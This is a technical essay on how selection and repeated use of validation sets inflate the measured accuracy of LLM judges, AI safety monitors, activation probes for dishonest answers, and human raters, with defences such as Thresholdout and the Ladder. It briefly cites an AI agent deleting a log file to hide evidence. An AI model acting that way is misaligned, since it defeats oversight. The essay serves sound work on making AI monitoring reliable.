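The main problem here is the selection criterion. Guerdan and colleagues proved that when people have to pick one answer, their choices aren't enough to determine which other answers they would have accepted, even if nobody makes a mistake. Collecting more labels of the same kind therefore doesn't solve the problem, but adding a "maybe" option can.

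Noise did play some part. In simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change the researchers tested. Careless mistakes by raters mattered less than expected, even at an error rate of 30%. Every judge is measured against the same labels, so mistakes in those labels have a limited effect on which judge is chosen.

### A judge that agrees with people but picks the wrong answer

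Developers often use a judge to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt, a method called best-of-n selection. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and four answers to each. The judge was GPT-5, and the reference scores were quality scores from an earlier evaluation.

Across all the answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference, which many teams would consider acceptable. But when the judge picked one of four answers to each prompt, it achieved only 21% of the gain over random picking that would come from always picking the best answer. It picked the best answer for 32% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random picking.

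Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts got good answers from every model and others got poor ones, which accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores. A judge can get a decent correlation by recognising which prompts get good answers, but that doesn't help it choose among four answers to one prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

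Ties made the problem worse. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and when it scored two answers to the same prompt, it gave them the same score 67% of the time. If four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge scores them all the same, the developer has to pick one at random and gets an average quality of about 0.74 instead of 0.90.

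Monitors can lose information in the same way. In a side experiment by Storf and colleagues, a monitor that answered only yes or no had a partial AUROC of about 0.27, compared with 0.905 when it gave a score from 1 to 10.

Noise can't explain the weak result, because the 95% confidence interval for the judge's gain runs only from 19% to 23%. The criterion was at fault, but it didn't necessarily select the wrong judge. Landesberg also compared five judges on a sample of 500 prompts:

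| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

A developer who chose by overall correlation would have picked GPT-5.2, which was also the best at selecting answers. The risk here was overestimating how useful a judge is. A developer choosing between only the bottom two judges might adopt Gemini 2.5 Flash because of its 0.47 correlation and gain very little.

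A judge can also do better on this criterion without getting better at choosing answers. Landesberg rescaled the judges' scores to fit the reference more closely, without changing how they ranked the answers. Overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the gain from selection barely changed. Adding easy cases has a similar effect. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the good answers apart.

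A judge sometimes does better when it compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one separately. On a set of 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. But the set included 500 very easy pairs, and in a stricter test with four answers per prompt, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring. A developer would have to test the method on the kind of choice the judge will make.

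### Comparing the chosen judges with people

Papers that select a judge often conclude that it is about as good as a human rater. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) checked this for the best judges from three software engineering studies. The judges had rated code summaries, commit messages and code readability.

The usual comparison is unfair to human raters because it compares the judge with the median of several human ratings, but compares human raters with one another. The median is a steadier target, since one person's quirks have little effect on it. He et al. instead compared each human rater with the median of the others.

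When GPT-4 rated how well commit messages explained the reason for a change, its agreement with the median human rating was 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Human raters' agreement with one another was 0.69, so GPT-4 appeared to be ahead, but the human figure rose to 0.78 under the fairer comparison. Across all nine comparisons, the published judges scored 0.03 to 0.30 below the human reference. Two of these gaps could be due to chance: the 0.03 gap on explaining the reason for a change, and the gap on readability, where the benchmark had only 124 pieces of code. The original studies had picked these judges using the same ratings, so any inflation from selection would have raised the judges' scores.

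Judges can appear better than people on items selected because people disagreed about them. For summaries on which all three raters gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo led the human reference by 0.43. The raters' measured agreement was bound to be low on these summaries, because their disagreement was the reason for selecting them. To test for this effect, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters to decide which summaries were contested. The human "judge" then had a similar lead, 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30.

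The judges therefore looked better than they were for two reasons. The overall comparison used the wrong criterion, and their apparent lead on contested items came largely from selection on noise, which here lowered the human score instead of raising the judges'.

It remains unclear whether the original studies picked the best of their candidate judges. He et al. rescored the judges on a scale where 0 matches random ratings and 1 matches human raters. On rating how well commit messages explain the reason for a change, GPT-4 scored 0.87 and QwQ-32B, one of the judges it had beaten in the original study, scored 0.91. The confidence intervals overlap, so 400 commit messages are too few to settle which is better.

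Newer models and methods that combine several AI raters didn't clearly help either. He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two combination methods. None agreed with the median better than the original judges did in more than four of the nine comparisons. The three newer models may have been at a disadvantage because they used prompts that the original studies had selected with older models.

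### Probes trained on a handful of positives

A developer with very few positive examples may decide not to tune its monitor at all. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this situation using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained the probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from as few as one to ten positive examples.

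Adding many negatives, which are easy to collect, helped when there were few positives. For spam, with one to ten positives, training on 1,750 negatives instead of only as many negatives as positives raised recall by about 9 percentage points at a false positive rate of 1%. For dishonest answers, using 340 negatives raised it by about 3 points. These averages cover the five probes with the highest AUROC. On text messages, a different kind of spam, the extra negatives lowered recall by about 3 points.

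Doubling the number of positives with synthetic examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 this way made performance worse on average, probably because the probes were learning the language model's writing style.

For the main results, the researchers fixed the probes' settings in advance, so they could train on all the positives and no setting could be chosen because of a lucky score on a tiny validation set. Suppose a developer with ten positives trained on only five and used the other five to choose among 13 probes, the number of designs in the study. If each probe had a true recall of 80% and their errors were independent, there would be a 99% chance that at least one caught all five and so got a perfect score despite its lower true recall.

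Tyagi and Heimersheim took some of their fixed settings, including which layer of the model to read for spam, from earlier research with far more labelled data. A developer with only a handful of positives can't check whether such settings suit a new kind of misbehaviour. In an appendix, Tyagi and Heimersheim tune the settings by cross-validation, which rotates the cases used for testing, but they use a separate pool of examples and don't include it in the count of positives. Those results therefore don't apply to a developer that has only ten positives in total.

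A developer that skips validation and trains on all its confirmed incidents also can't tell which probe design to trust or how many attacks it would miss. Spam and dishonest answers are plentiful, so Tyagi and Heimersheim had a separate test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives. They could use it to measure recall and see which five of their designs worked best.

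## Does the same effect arise when people are chosen as trusted raters?

The same effect arises with people. A developer that hires the applicants with the best scores on a short test will overestimate their accuracy, because some of them were lucky with the questions. These tests tend to be short because a person can't label thousands of cases overnight, as a monitor can. But people can improve or get worse after they are hired, so their later performance is harder to predict than a monitor's.

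### How developers screen raters

In a qualification test, applicants label cases whose answers the developer already knows. The developer hires those who reach a pass mark or rank near the top. It can also mix known-answer questions into the ordinary work to keep scoring raters after hiring them. When a task has no settled answer, such as deciding which of two summaries is better, the developer may score applicants by how often they agree with an expert or with most other applicants.

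OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback, using a screening test based partly on agreement with the researchers' own labels. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the raters who passed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that hadn't taken the test agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore didn't produce a group with unusually high internal agreement. The test may still have worked, because two raters can agree and both be wrong.

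### Two hundred applicants and twenty questions

Suppose 200 people apply to be raters. Their true accuracy averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each answers 20 test questions, and the developer hires the 20 with the highest scores.

If true accuracy follows a beta distribution, the people hired score about 96% on the test, but their true accuracy averages only about 84%. About four applicants get every question right and another 15 or so miss one. Even those with perfect scores have an expected true accuracy of only 85%.

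This is regression to the mean. People selected for an extreme score tend to score closer to the average the next time, even if their ability hasn't changed. With 20 questions, the noise in one score is about 9 points, which gives a reliability ratio of about 0.24. Only about a quarter of an applicant's lead is therefore likely to reflect ability.

The test still helps, since the developer gets raters who are 4 points more accurate than average. The 20 applicants with the highest true accuracy would average about 88%, so regret is also about 4 points, compared with inflation of 12 points.

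Using a pass mark doesn't avoid the problem. If the developer accepts anyone with at least 18 correct answers, about 49 people pass. They average 92% on the test, but their true accuracy averages 83%. A test of 100 questions would cut the top 20's inflation to about 4 points, but the developer would have to pay for 20,000 answers instead of 4,000.

### The forecasters who stayed on top

The Good Judgment Project provides much better evidence about what happens to people after selection. It won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events, and the project scored their estimates once the outcomes were known. It then invited the top 2% to become "superforecasters" and work in elite teams.

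*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how experts disagreed about whether this would work. Some thought the winners had been lucky and would soon fall back toward average, while others expected past performance and intelligence to carry over.

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) first used 85 questions to select the 60 top performers. They put them in five teams of 12 and scored them the next year, when 114 questions closed. These forecasters beat every other group by a wide margin, and the researchers found no evidence of regression to the mean. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that they maintained high accuracy for two years in a row.

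Selection alone should have caused the top forecasters' scores to fall toward the mean the following year. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a correlation of 0.65 between performance in one year and the next, a figure taken from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in the year of selection and, given that correlation, should average about 1.6 the following year.

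The correlation may have been lower for ordinary forecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation between seasons of 0.38 for people who submitted probabilities and 0.20 for people who traded in play-money markets. But it leaves out anyone who reached the top 2%, and removing the highest scorers tends to lower a correlation.

The superforecasters probably avoided the fall because their circumstances changed. They had a new title and more capable teammates, and they worked much harder. In the second year they made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary teams.

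*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) estimated how much the elite teams contributed by comparing forecasters just above the cutoff for an invitation with those just below it, who had been almost equally accurate in the first year. Receiving an invitation raised second-year accuracy by 0.265 standard deviations of forecasters' scores on a question. The expected fall is on a different scale, so this result doesn't show whether the teams made up for all of it. It does support the 2015 paper's description of superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created".

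The group's steady average also hides changes among its members. AI Impacts reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, so about 30% lost it.

A developer that hires the top scorers and has them label cases alone gives them none of these advantages, so it should expect their accuracy to be well below their test scores. It may also have far less evidence to select on. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) recommends asking at least 100 questions before picking the top 2% of forecasters.

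### What can change after the test

Human raters can learn from their work, unlike a monitor with a fixed model and prompt. Mellers and colleagues found that about 45 minutes of training in probability improved forecasts over the following year. A developer that rejects everyone below a pass mark may therefore lose people who would have become good raters with a little training.

Raters can also get tired or bored. An applicant may read 20 test cases carefully and then skim the 400th transcript of the week. The test would overstate that person's accuracy at work even if there had been only one applicant. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because it would only give the developer a more precise estimate of how accurate the person is when careful.

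Known-answer questions mixed into the ordinary work can reveal such a decline, but only if raters don't recognise them. If the questions are unusually clear or keep reappearing, raters may take extra care over them or share the answers. Their measured accuracy then stays high while their other labels get worse.

### Scoring raters without known answers

Agreement with the majority is easy to measure, but scoring applicants by it can reward shared mistakes. Suppose seven of ten applicants think an agent that deletes a log file is tidying up, and the other three realise that it is hiding evidence. The three careful applicants would lose a point on every such case.

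*The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions* (Lee and Lee, 2017) compared data from nine domains and found that the relationship between the size of a majority and its accuracy varied widely. A developer would therefore need some questions with known answers to learn how well agreement predicts accuracy on its own task.

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating raters' accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. It requires several raters to label the same cases, and works as follows:

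1. Take the majority label as a provisional answer for each case.
2. Use these answers to estimate each rater's error rates, separately for each possible true label.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label for every case, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Separate error rates are useful for safety work because a rater who misses harmful cases needs different treatment from one who raises too many false alarms.

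A simplified version with three raters shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Assume that each rater is equally accurate on harmful and harmless cases, does better than chance, and makes mistakes independently of the others. If raters 1 and 2 have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and agree on a share A₁₂ of the cases, then

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Each pair of raters gives one such equation, so there are three equations for three unknown accuracies. If raters 1 and 2 agree on 78% of cases, raters 1 and 3 on 74%, and raters 2 and 3 on 71%, their accuracies must be 90%, 85% and 80%.

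The result depends heavily on an assumption that Dawid and Skene's full method also makes, that raters' mistakes are independent once the true label of a case is fixed. Suppose raters 2 and 3 learned from the same misleading guide and now agree on 85% of cases, though their accuracies are still 85% and 80%. The equations then give 81% for rater 1, 95% for rater 2 and 89% for rater 3. Rater 1, the best of the three, is now ranked last because the calculation counts the other two raters' shared mistakes as evidence that they are right.

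### Choosing a judge that agrees with the chosen raters

If a developer hires raters based on a short test and then picks a judge for agreeing with them, mistakes in choosing the raters affect the choice of judge.

Suppose the developer hires the 20 top scorers from the earlier example and has one of them label each case as harmful or harmless. It believes the labels are 96% correct, but they are 84% correct. In 1,000 cases, 160 labels are wrong. The developer then compares two judges:

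| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Agreement on the 840 correct labels | 756 cases | 760 cases |
| Agreement on the 160 wrong labels | 16 cases | 120 cases |
| Total agreement with the labels | 77% | 88% |

Judge B repeats most of the raters' mistakes, while Judge A's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. The developer picks Judge B and loses 10 points of accuracy. Labelling more cases in the same way wouldn't help, because Judge B really does agree with these raters more often.

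The screening method can make such shared mistakes more common. If the developer hires the people who agree most with one expert, the developer favours applicants who share that expert's blind spots, and then favours judges that share them too.

When the developer then chooses a judge by its agreement with the raters, a small selection set lets luck inflate the winner's score. Suppose the developer compares 20 judges on 100 cases, each judge has a true accuracy of 85%, and the judges and raters all make mistakes independently. Because some of the raters' labels are wrong, the average judge agrees with them only about 74% of the time. The top scorer reaches about 80%, which is closer to its true accuracy only because luck partly offsets the effect of the wrong labels. If the judges and raters share mistakes, luck and wrong labels can both raise the score.

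A related problem arises when the people whose labels train a model also evaluate it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls this "perilous" because the model may learn to exploit quirks in their labelling. Labels from qualified people who had no part in the training or screening would provide a more independent check.

### One good rater or several?

A developer may get better labels by combining several raters than by searching for the best one. In the earlier example, an applicant with a perfect test score has an expected accuracy of 85%. Applicants picked at random average only 80%, but a majority vote of three of them is right about 90% of the time if their mistakes are independent. Under the same assumption, a majority vote of three of the people hired, who average 84%, would be right about 93% of the time.

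Shared mistakes reduce this benefit. Suppose all the raters get the same 10% of cases wrong, perhaps because the instructions are misleading, and their other mistakes are independent. Three raters who are each 80% accurate then reach about 87% together, and adding more raters can't raise this above 90%.

*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), an early draft of a paper published in 2014, compared several ways of using a panel's estimates. It analysed 40 sets of laboratory estimates, from nearly 1,400 people, and about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. The table shows how much each method reduced error compared with the panel's average member. The small crowds had two to ten members, and the figures are averages over these sizes.

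| Estimate used | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in the latest round | 12% | 15% |
| Best person on past record | 25% | 10% |
| Small crowd, chosen on the latest round | 34% | 26% |
| Small crowd, chosen on past record | 42% | 24% |
| Average of everyone | 37% | 21% |

In 35 of the 40 laboratory datasets, averaging everyone's judgments beat relying on the person who did best in the latest round. The small crowds also did much better than the best individuals, but their advantage over averaging everyone was less certain. Among the economists, that advantage was statistically significant for crowds chosen on the latest round. The published version covers 90 datasets and recommends crowds of about five people.

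The economist Sung Won Sohn's record illustrates why relying on the top scorer is risky. He was the most accurate of roughly 50 forecasters on a *Wall Street Journal* panel in the second half of 2005. In the next six months, he ranked 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation.

People still tend to prefer a single expert. When Mannes and colleagues asked students to choose between one economist's forecast and the average of 11, the students chose one economist 80% of the time. The whole experiment had 80 students, some of whom could also pick small groups of economists. Only 16 of the 80 did better than they would have by always averaging all 11 forecasts.

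Selection and averaging can work well together. In the forecasting tournament, Atanasov and colleagues found that elite crowds of 122 and 139 people had error scores 21% lower than those of ordinary crowds more than three times as large. Some of this advantage may have come from their experience in elite teams rather than from selection. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, a study of fantasy soccer, also found that smaller crowds chosen on past performance could beat larger ones.

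A developer that combines raters' judgements should also consider how much each rater improves the group's accuracy. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* analysed 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 events and found that weighting people by this contribution worked better than weighting them equally or by their individual accuracy. A rater with an unremarkable test score can still be valuable if they make different mistakes from everyone else, but the developer needs questions with known answers to measure this.

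Majority voting works poorly when only one rater has the knowledge a case requires. If a security specialist recognises an attack that four general reviewers miss, a majority vote will clear the transcript. The developer could instead send such cases to specialists, or let a single well-explained objection trigger another review.

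## Why does using the same validation set repeatedly make matters worse?

The formulas for inflation assume that the developer fixes the pool of candidates in advance. In practice, developers score a few prompts, drop the weak ones, rewrite the promising ones and score the new versions on the same cases. Storf and colleagues worked this way when they refined their best monitors over several rounds.

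Adaptive reuse means using the same labelled cases again after earlier results on them have shaped what the developer tries next. It can inflate scores far more than choosing the best of a fixed pool of candidates. Adaptive data analysis, a field that took shape around 2014, studies how large the error can become and how to limit it.

### Why counting the candidates isn't enough

Correcting for the number of candidates works when the pool is fixed because chance results on the selection set did not influence how any candidate was created.

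Reusing a validation set makes matters worse when scores influence the next attempt. Suppose a prompt scores well partly because it happens to suit three odd transcripts. If the developer writes five variations of it, they will probably suit the same three transcripts, so all five scores will tend to be too high even before the developer chooses among them. Counting the variations as five more candidates doesn't account for this bias.

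The count is also too low because it omits the prompts the developer would have written in the second round if the first-round scores had been different. A valid correction has to cover every prompt the developer might have tried, which can be an enormous number.

### The majority-vote attack

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how bad this can get in machine learning competitions, where entrants submit answers for cases with hidden labels and see only their score.

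Suppose someone labels 100 transcripts "harmful" or "harmless" by flipping a coin. Nothing can predict such labels, so every monitor has a true accuracy of 50%. A developer who sees only scores can still appear to do much better:

1. Create 100 guessers, each of which labels every transcript at random.
2. Get each guesser's score on the 100 transcripts.
3. Reverse all the answers of any guesser that scored below 50%.
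4. Label each transcript by a majority vote of the 100 guessers.

The vote will be right on about 79% of these transcripts. On new ones it will be right half the time.

The attack works by adding up many small pieces of luck. A random guesser's score on n cases has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which is 5 points here. Its average distance from 50% is about 0.8 times that, or 4 points. After the third step, the guessers therefore average 54% on these transcripts. On a typical transcript, about 54 of the 100 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 5 votes, so the majority is right whenever the count doesn't fall short by more than 0.8 standard deviations. For k guessers and n cases, the general formula is

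apparent accuracy ≈ Φ(0.8·√(k/n))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and 0.8 is √(2/π) rounded. The same factor appears in an example in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), where an analyst checks the sign of each of many useless measurements and then combines them.

Blum and Hardt's original version drops the guessers that score below 50% instead of reversing their guesses. That leaves about half as many voters, and the apparent accuracy is about 71%.

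The table compares the majority vote with simply keeping the best guesser, using 100 cases with coin-flip labels:

| Number of guessers | Score of the best guesser | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 60% |
| 100 | 63% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 99% |

A developer who corrected the vote's score for having tried 101 candidates would subtract about 13 points, but the score is inflated by 29 points. The best guesser's inflation grows roughly with √(ln k), while the vote's grows with √k until the score approaches 100%.

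Regret can also be large. If the labels were meaningful and the developer also had a monitor with a true accuracy of 70%, a worthless vote that scored 79% on the validation set would usually beat it.

Few developers would overfit to a validation set on purpose, but ordinary work can have a similar effect. A developer might test 100 small additions to a prompt on the same validation set, keep those that raised the score and combine them. Some would have helped only by luck, and the combined prompt's score would be inflated by those lucky gains together.

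Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a similar routine. They gave each case a random label and 10,000 random attributes, then used 10,000 cases for training and held out another 10,000. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations on the training set. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out cases, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50% on random labels. Even a validation set of 10,000 cases doesn't prevent overfitting if the developer checks enough choices against it.

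### Adding noise to the scores

One defence is to add random noise to every score before the developer sees it. In the attack with 100 guessers and 100 cases, noise with a standard deviation of 10 points would cause the developer to reverse many guessers that should have been left unchanged, and the vote's average score would fall from 79% to about 64%.

The added noise makes each score much less useful because it is twice the sampling error. With 10,000 cases, noise of 1 point would have the same effect against 10,000 guessers. The method therefore works much better for large datasets than for small ones.

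Dwork and colleagues chose the amount of noise using differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists developed to protect people whose records are in a database. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one case, and any set of possible outputs O,

Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ

If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, replacing one case can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11. The developer therefore can't learn much about any single case from such answers, however they process them. Any candidate the developer builds from the answers depends only slightly on any single case, which limits how closely it can fit chance patterns in the whole set.

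The 2015 paper bounds the chance that a candidate's score on the hidden cases exceeds its true performance by τ or more. If the whole process that produces the candidate is private with ε = τ and δ = 0, that chance is at most 3e^(−τ²n), where n is the number of hidden cases. For τ of 10 points and 1,000 cases, the bound is about 1 in 7,000. For 100 cases, the bound is above 1, so it provides no guarantee.

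Privacy weakens with each answer, but more slowly than one might expect. For small ε, the total loss over m answers grows roughly with √m, which is why noise allows more questions than exact scores do. The first paper by Dwork and colleagues compares how many cases a developer needs if all m answers are to be within τ of the truth. Leaving out constants:

- If the developer fixes all m questions in advance, the number of cases grows with log m/τ².
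- If the developer chooses questions adaptively and sees exact scores, it has to grow in proportion to m. Using a fresh batch of cases for every question also leads to growth of roughly this kind.
- With noisy answers, √m·(log m)^(3/2)/τ^(5/2) cases are enough.
- A much slower algorithm needs only log m·log|X|/τ⁴ cases, where |X| is the number of different cases that could possibly occur.

The number of questions the last method can handle grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. But its running time grows in proportion to |X|, which is astronomically large for data such as transcripts.

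The paper also shows that the number of cases needed can scale with the number of rounds, meaning the number of times results change what the analyst asks next. With r rounds, r·log m/τ² cases are enough. A developer who tests 50 prompts in four planned rounds could use one fresh batch per round instead of one per prompt.

### Why no fast method can answer every question

A fast algorithm that adds noise to its answers can handle a number of adaptive questions that grows roughly with n², where n is the number of samples. Computer scientists then asked whether a better algorithm could handle many more.

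Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient algorithm can stay accurate on about n³ adaptively chosen questions. Their proof describes an analyst who works out which cases are in the hidden set. It uses fingerprinting codes, which companies can use to mark copies of a film so that they can trace a pirated copy to a buyer. The analyst proceeds as follows:

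1. Ask about n² questions whose accurate answers reveal one of the hidden cases.
2. Exclude that case from later questions and repeat until only a few hidden cases remain unknown.
3. Ask a question on which the hidden cases give a very different answer from the population they came from.

An algorithm might try to avoid this by using what the questions reveal about cases outside the hidden set. The analyst prevents that by encrypting the parts of each question that concern those cases.

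*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to the order of n² questions. It used codes in which each question depends on earlier answers, so the analyst can find all the hidden cases without starting again for each one. Adding noise to the answers nearly reaches this limit, so no efficient algorithm can do much better in general.

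Both proofs assume that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The cases must also have enough features that the number of possible cases grows faster than any fixed power of n. If a case has about n² yes-or-no features, Steinke and Ullman's limit applies even to algorithms with unlimited computing power.

The analyst in these proofs also knows the distribution of cases and is trying to cause an error. A developer looking for a good monitor doesn't know the distribution and has no reason to ask questions designed to cause an error. The results rule out a fast method that is safe for every analyst, but they don't rule out methods that answer fewer questions or reveal less in each answer.

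### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in their 2015 paper, reveals little about the hidden cases unless a candidate has overfitted elsewhere. The developer has a training set that they can study freely and a hidden holdout set that only the algorithm can read. Before starting, they choose a threshold such as 4 points, a level of noise and a budget B. For each candidate, Thresholdout then does the following:

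1. It calculates the candidate's score on both sets.
2. It adds noise to the threshold and checks whether the gap between the two scores exceeds it.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score with noise added. It also subtracts one from the budget and draws part of the threshold's noise again.
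5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If a prompt scores 90% on the training set and 88% on the holdout set, the answer would probably be 90%. If it scores only 70% on the holdout set, the answer would be near 70% and would use up one unit of the budget.

The number of cases, n, needed to guarantee answers accurate to within τ grows with (log m)/τ² times either B or roughly √B, whichever gives the smaller n. The number of questions, m, can therefore be exponential in n, as long as the budget, B, grows more slowly than n². Most questions barely increase the number of cases needed because their answers confirm what the training set already suggested.

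However, the constants in the proof are very large. If a developer wants to ask 50 questions and get every answer within 10 points of the truth, at 95% confidence, the published theorem requires about 1.3 million holdout cases, even with a budget of one.

In their simulation with random labels, Dwork and colleagues used much less noise than the proof requires, and Thresholdout still prevented overfitting to the 10,000 holdout cases. They say the proof's settings aren't intended for direct use. A developer can therefore choose between impractical settings backed by a proof and settings that worked in a simulation but have no guarantee.

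### The Ladder

A developer who is looking for the best monitor doesn't need an accurate score for every bad one. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, gives a new score only when a candidate clearly beats the best so far:

1. Choose a step size, such as 5 points.
2. Score each new candidate privately on the hidden cases.
3. If it beats the announced best by more than the step, round its score to the nearest multiple of the step and announce that as the new best.
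4. Otherwise, announce the old best again.

If the best score so far is 80%, a candidate that scores 83% is reported as scoring 80%, and one that scores 87% is reported as scoring 85%.

This greatly weakens the majority-vote attack. If 100 random guessers submitted one after another, only about five would beat every earlier score, even if the step were zero. The developer learns that those five are a little better than average on these cases, but learns almost nothing about the other 95.

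For k submissions and n hidden cases, the error in the announced best score is at most of the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

With exact scores, the majority-vote attack can produce an error of the order of √(k/n). The Ladder's guaranteed error grows extremely slowly with k, but it shrinks only with about the cube root of n, so the developer needs about eight times as many cases to halve it, instead of the usual four. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √((log k)/n), even if the developer fixes every candidate in advance.

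They offer a version that sets its own step size. A candidate must beat the previous best by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between the two. In an attack on 4,000 hidden labels, the usual practice of releasing almost exact scores led to a large bias, while this version kept the bias small. On real submissions to a competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as the organisers' own method.

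The Ladder may also explain why adaptive reuse sometimes does little damage. A developer who sees every score but acts only on those well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder's rule. A developer who responds to every half-point difference runs a much greater risk of overfitting.

### Counting everything the developer could have learned

The proof behind the Ladder depends on description length, the number of bits needed to write down everything the developer has learned from the hidden cases. If that information fits in b bits, it has at most 2^b possible versions. Each version leads to one next candidate, so there are at most 2^b candidates the developer could have tried. In principle, someone could have listed them all in advance, so the ordinary correction for a fixed pool is valid again.

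If M is the number of candidates on that list, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every score is within

√(ln(2M/δ)/(2n))

of the truth. In the majority-vote attack, the developer learns one useful bit from each of 100 guessers, so the final vote could be any of 2^100 combinations. For 100 cases and 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin of 60 points, which is useless and is consistent with the attack's success.

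The developer can reduce the number of candidates that the correction must cover by asking only whether each one passes. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes setting a pass mark in advance, revealing only "pass" or "fail" for each candidate, and stopping after one or a few passes. Until the first pass, every answer is "fail", so the developer could have chosen the same candidates in advance by assuming that each would fail. If they stop at the first pass, the correction for 50 attempts is therefore the same as for 50 candidates fixed in advance.

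Bad candidates can use up Thresholdout's budget, whereas the Generic Holdout allows a number of failures exponential in n but only a few passes. The Generic Holdout therefore suits a developer who needs one acceptable monitor. Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend keeping a further set of cases if the developer also wants an accurate estimate of that monitor's performance.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) analyses a one-bit form of the Ladder, in which the developer learns after each attempt only whether the new candidate beats the best so far. In the paper's experiments, AI research agents did about as well with this feedback as with full scores.

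The first candidate always counts as an improvement. If the developer allows T attempts, the number of ways to reach the j-th improvement is at most the number of ways to place the other j − 1 improvements among the remaining T − 1 attempts. This gives a margin of

√(ln(2N/δⱼ)/(2n)), where N = C(T − 1, j − 1)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and δⱼ is the share of the permitted chance of error that goes to the j-th improvement. With 50 attempts, up to seven improvements and an overall confidence of 95%, there is only one way to reach the first improvement but about 14 million ways to reach the seventh. If the developer divides the chance of error equally among the seven, the margins are as follows:

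| Hidden cases | Margin at the first improvement | Margin at the seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 17 points | 33 points |
| 40 | 27 points | 53 points |

Recall is measured only on positive cases. If a developer has 40 confirmed incidents and the seventh improvement has a measured recall of 93%, the developer could be sure only that its true recall is above 40%. By comparison, a single monitor chosen in advance, with 80% accuracy on 100 cases, has an ordinary 95% interval of about 8 points either way.

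Bertran and colleagues also use a tighter formula, which can nearly halve the margin when accuracy is high but helps less with small sets. If the seventh improvement scores 95% on 100 cases, its true accuracy could still be as low as about 68% under the tighter formula.

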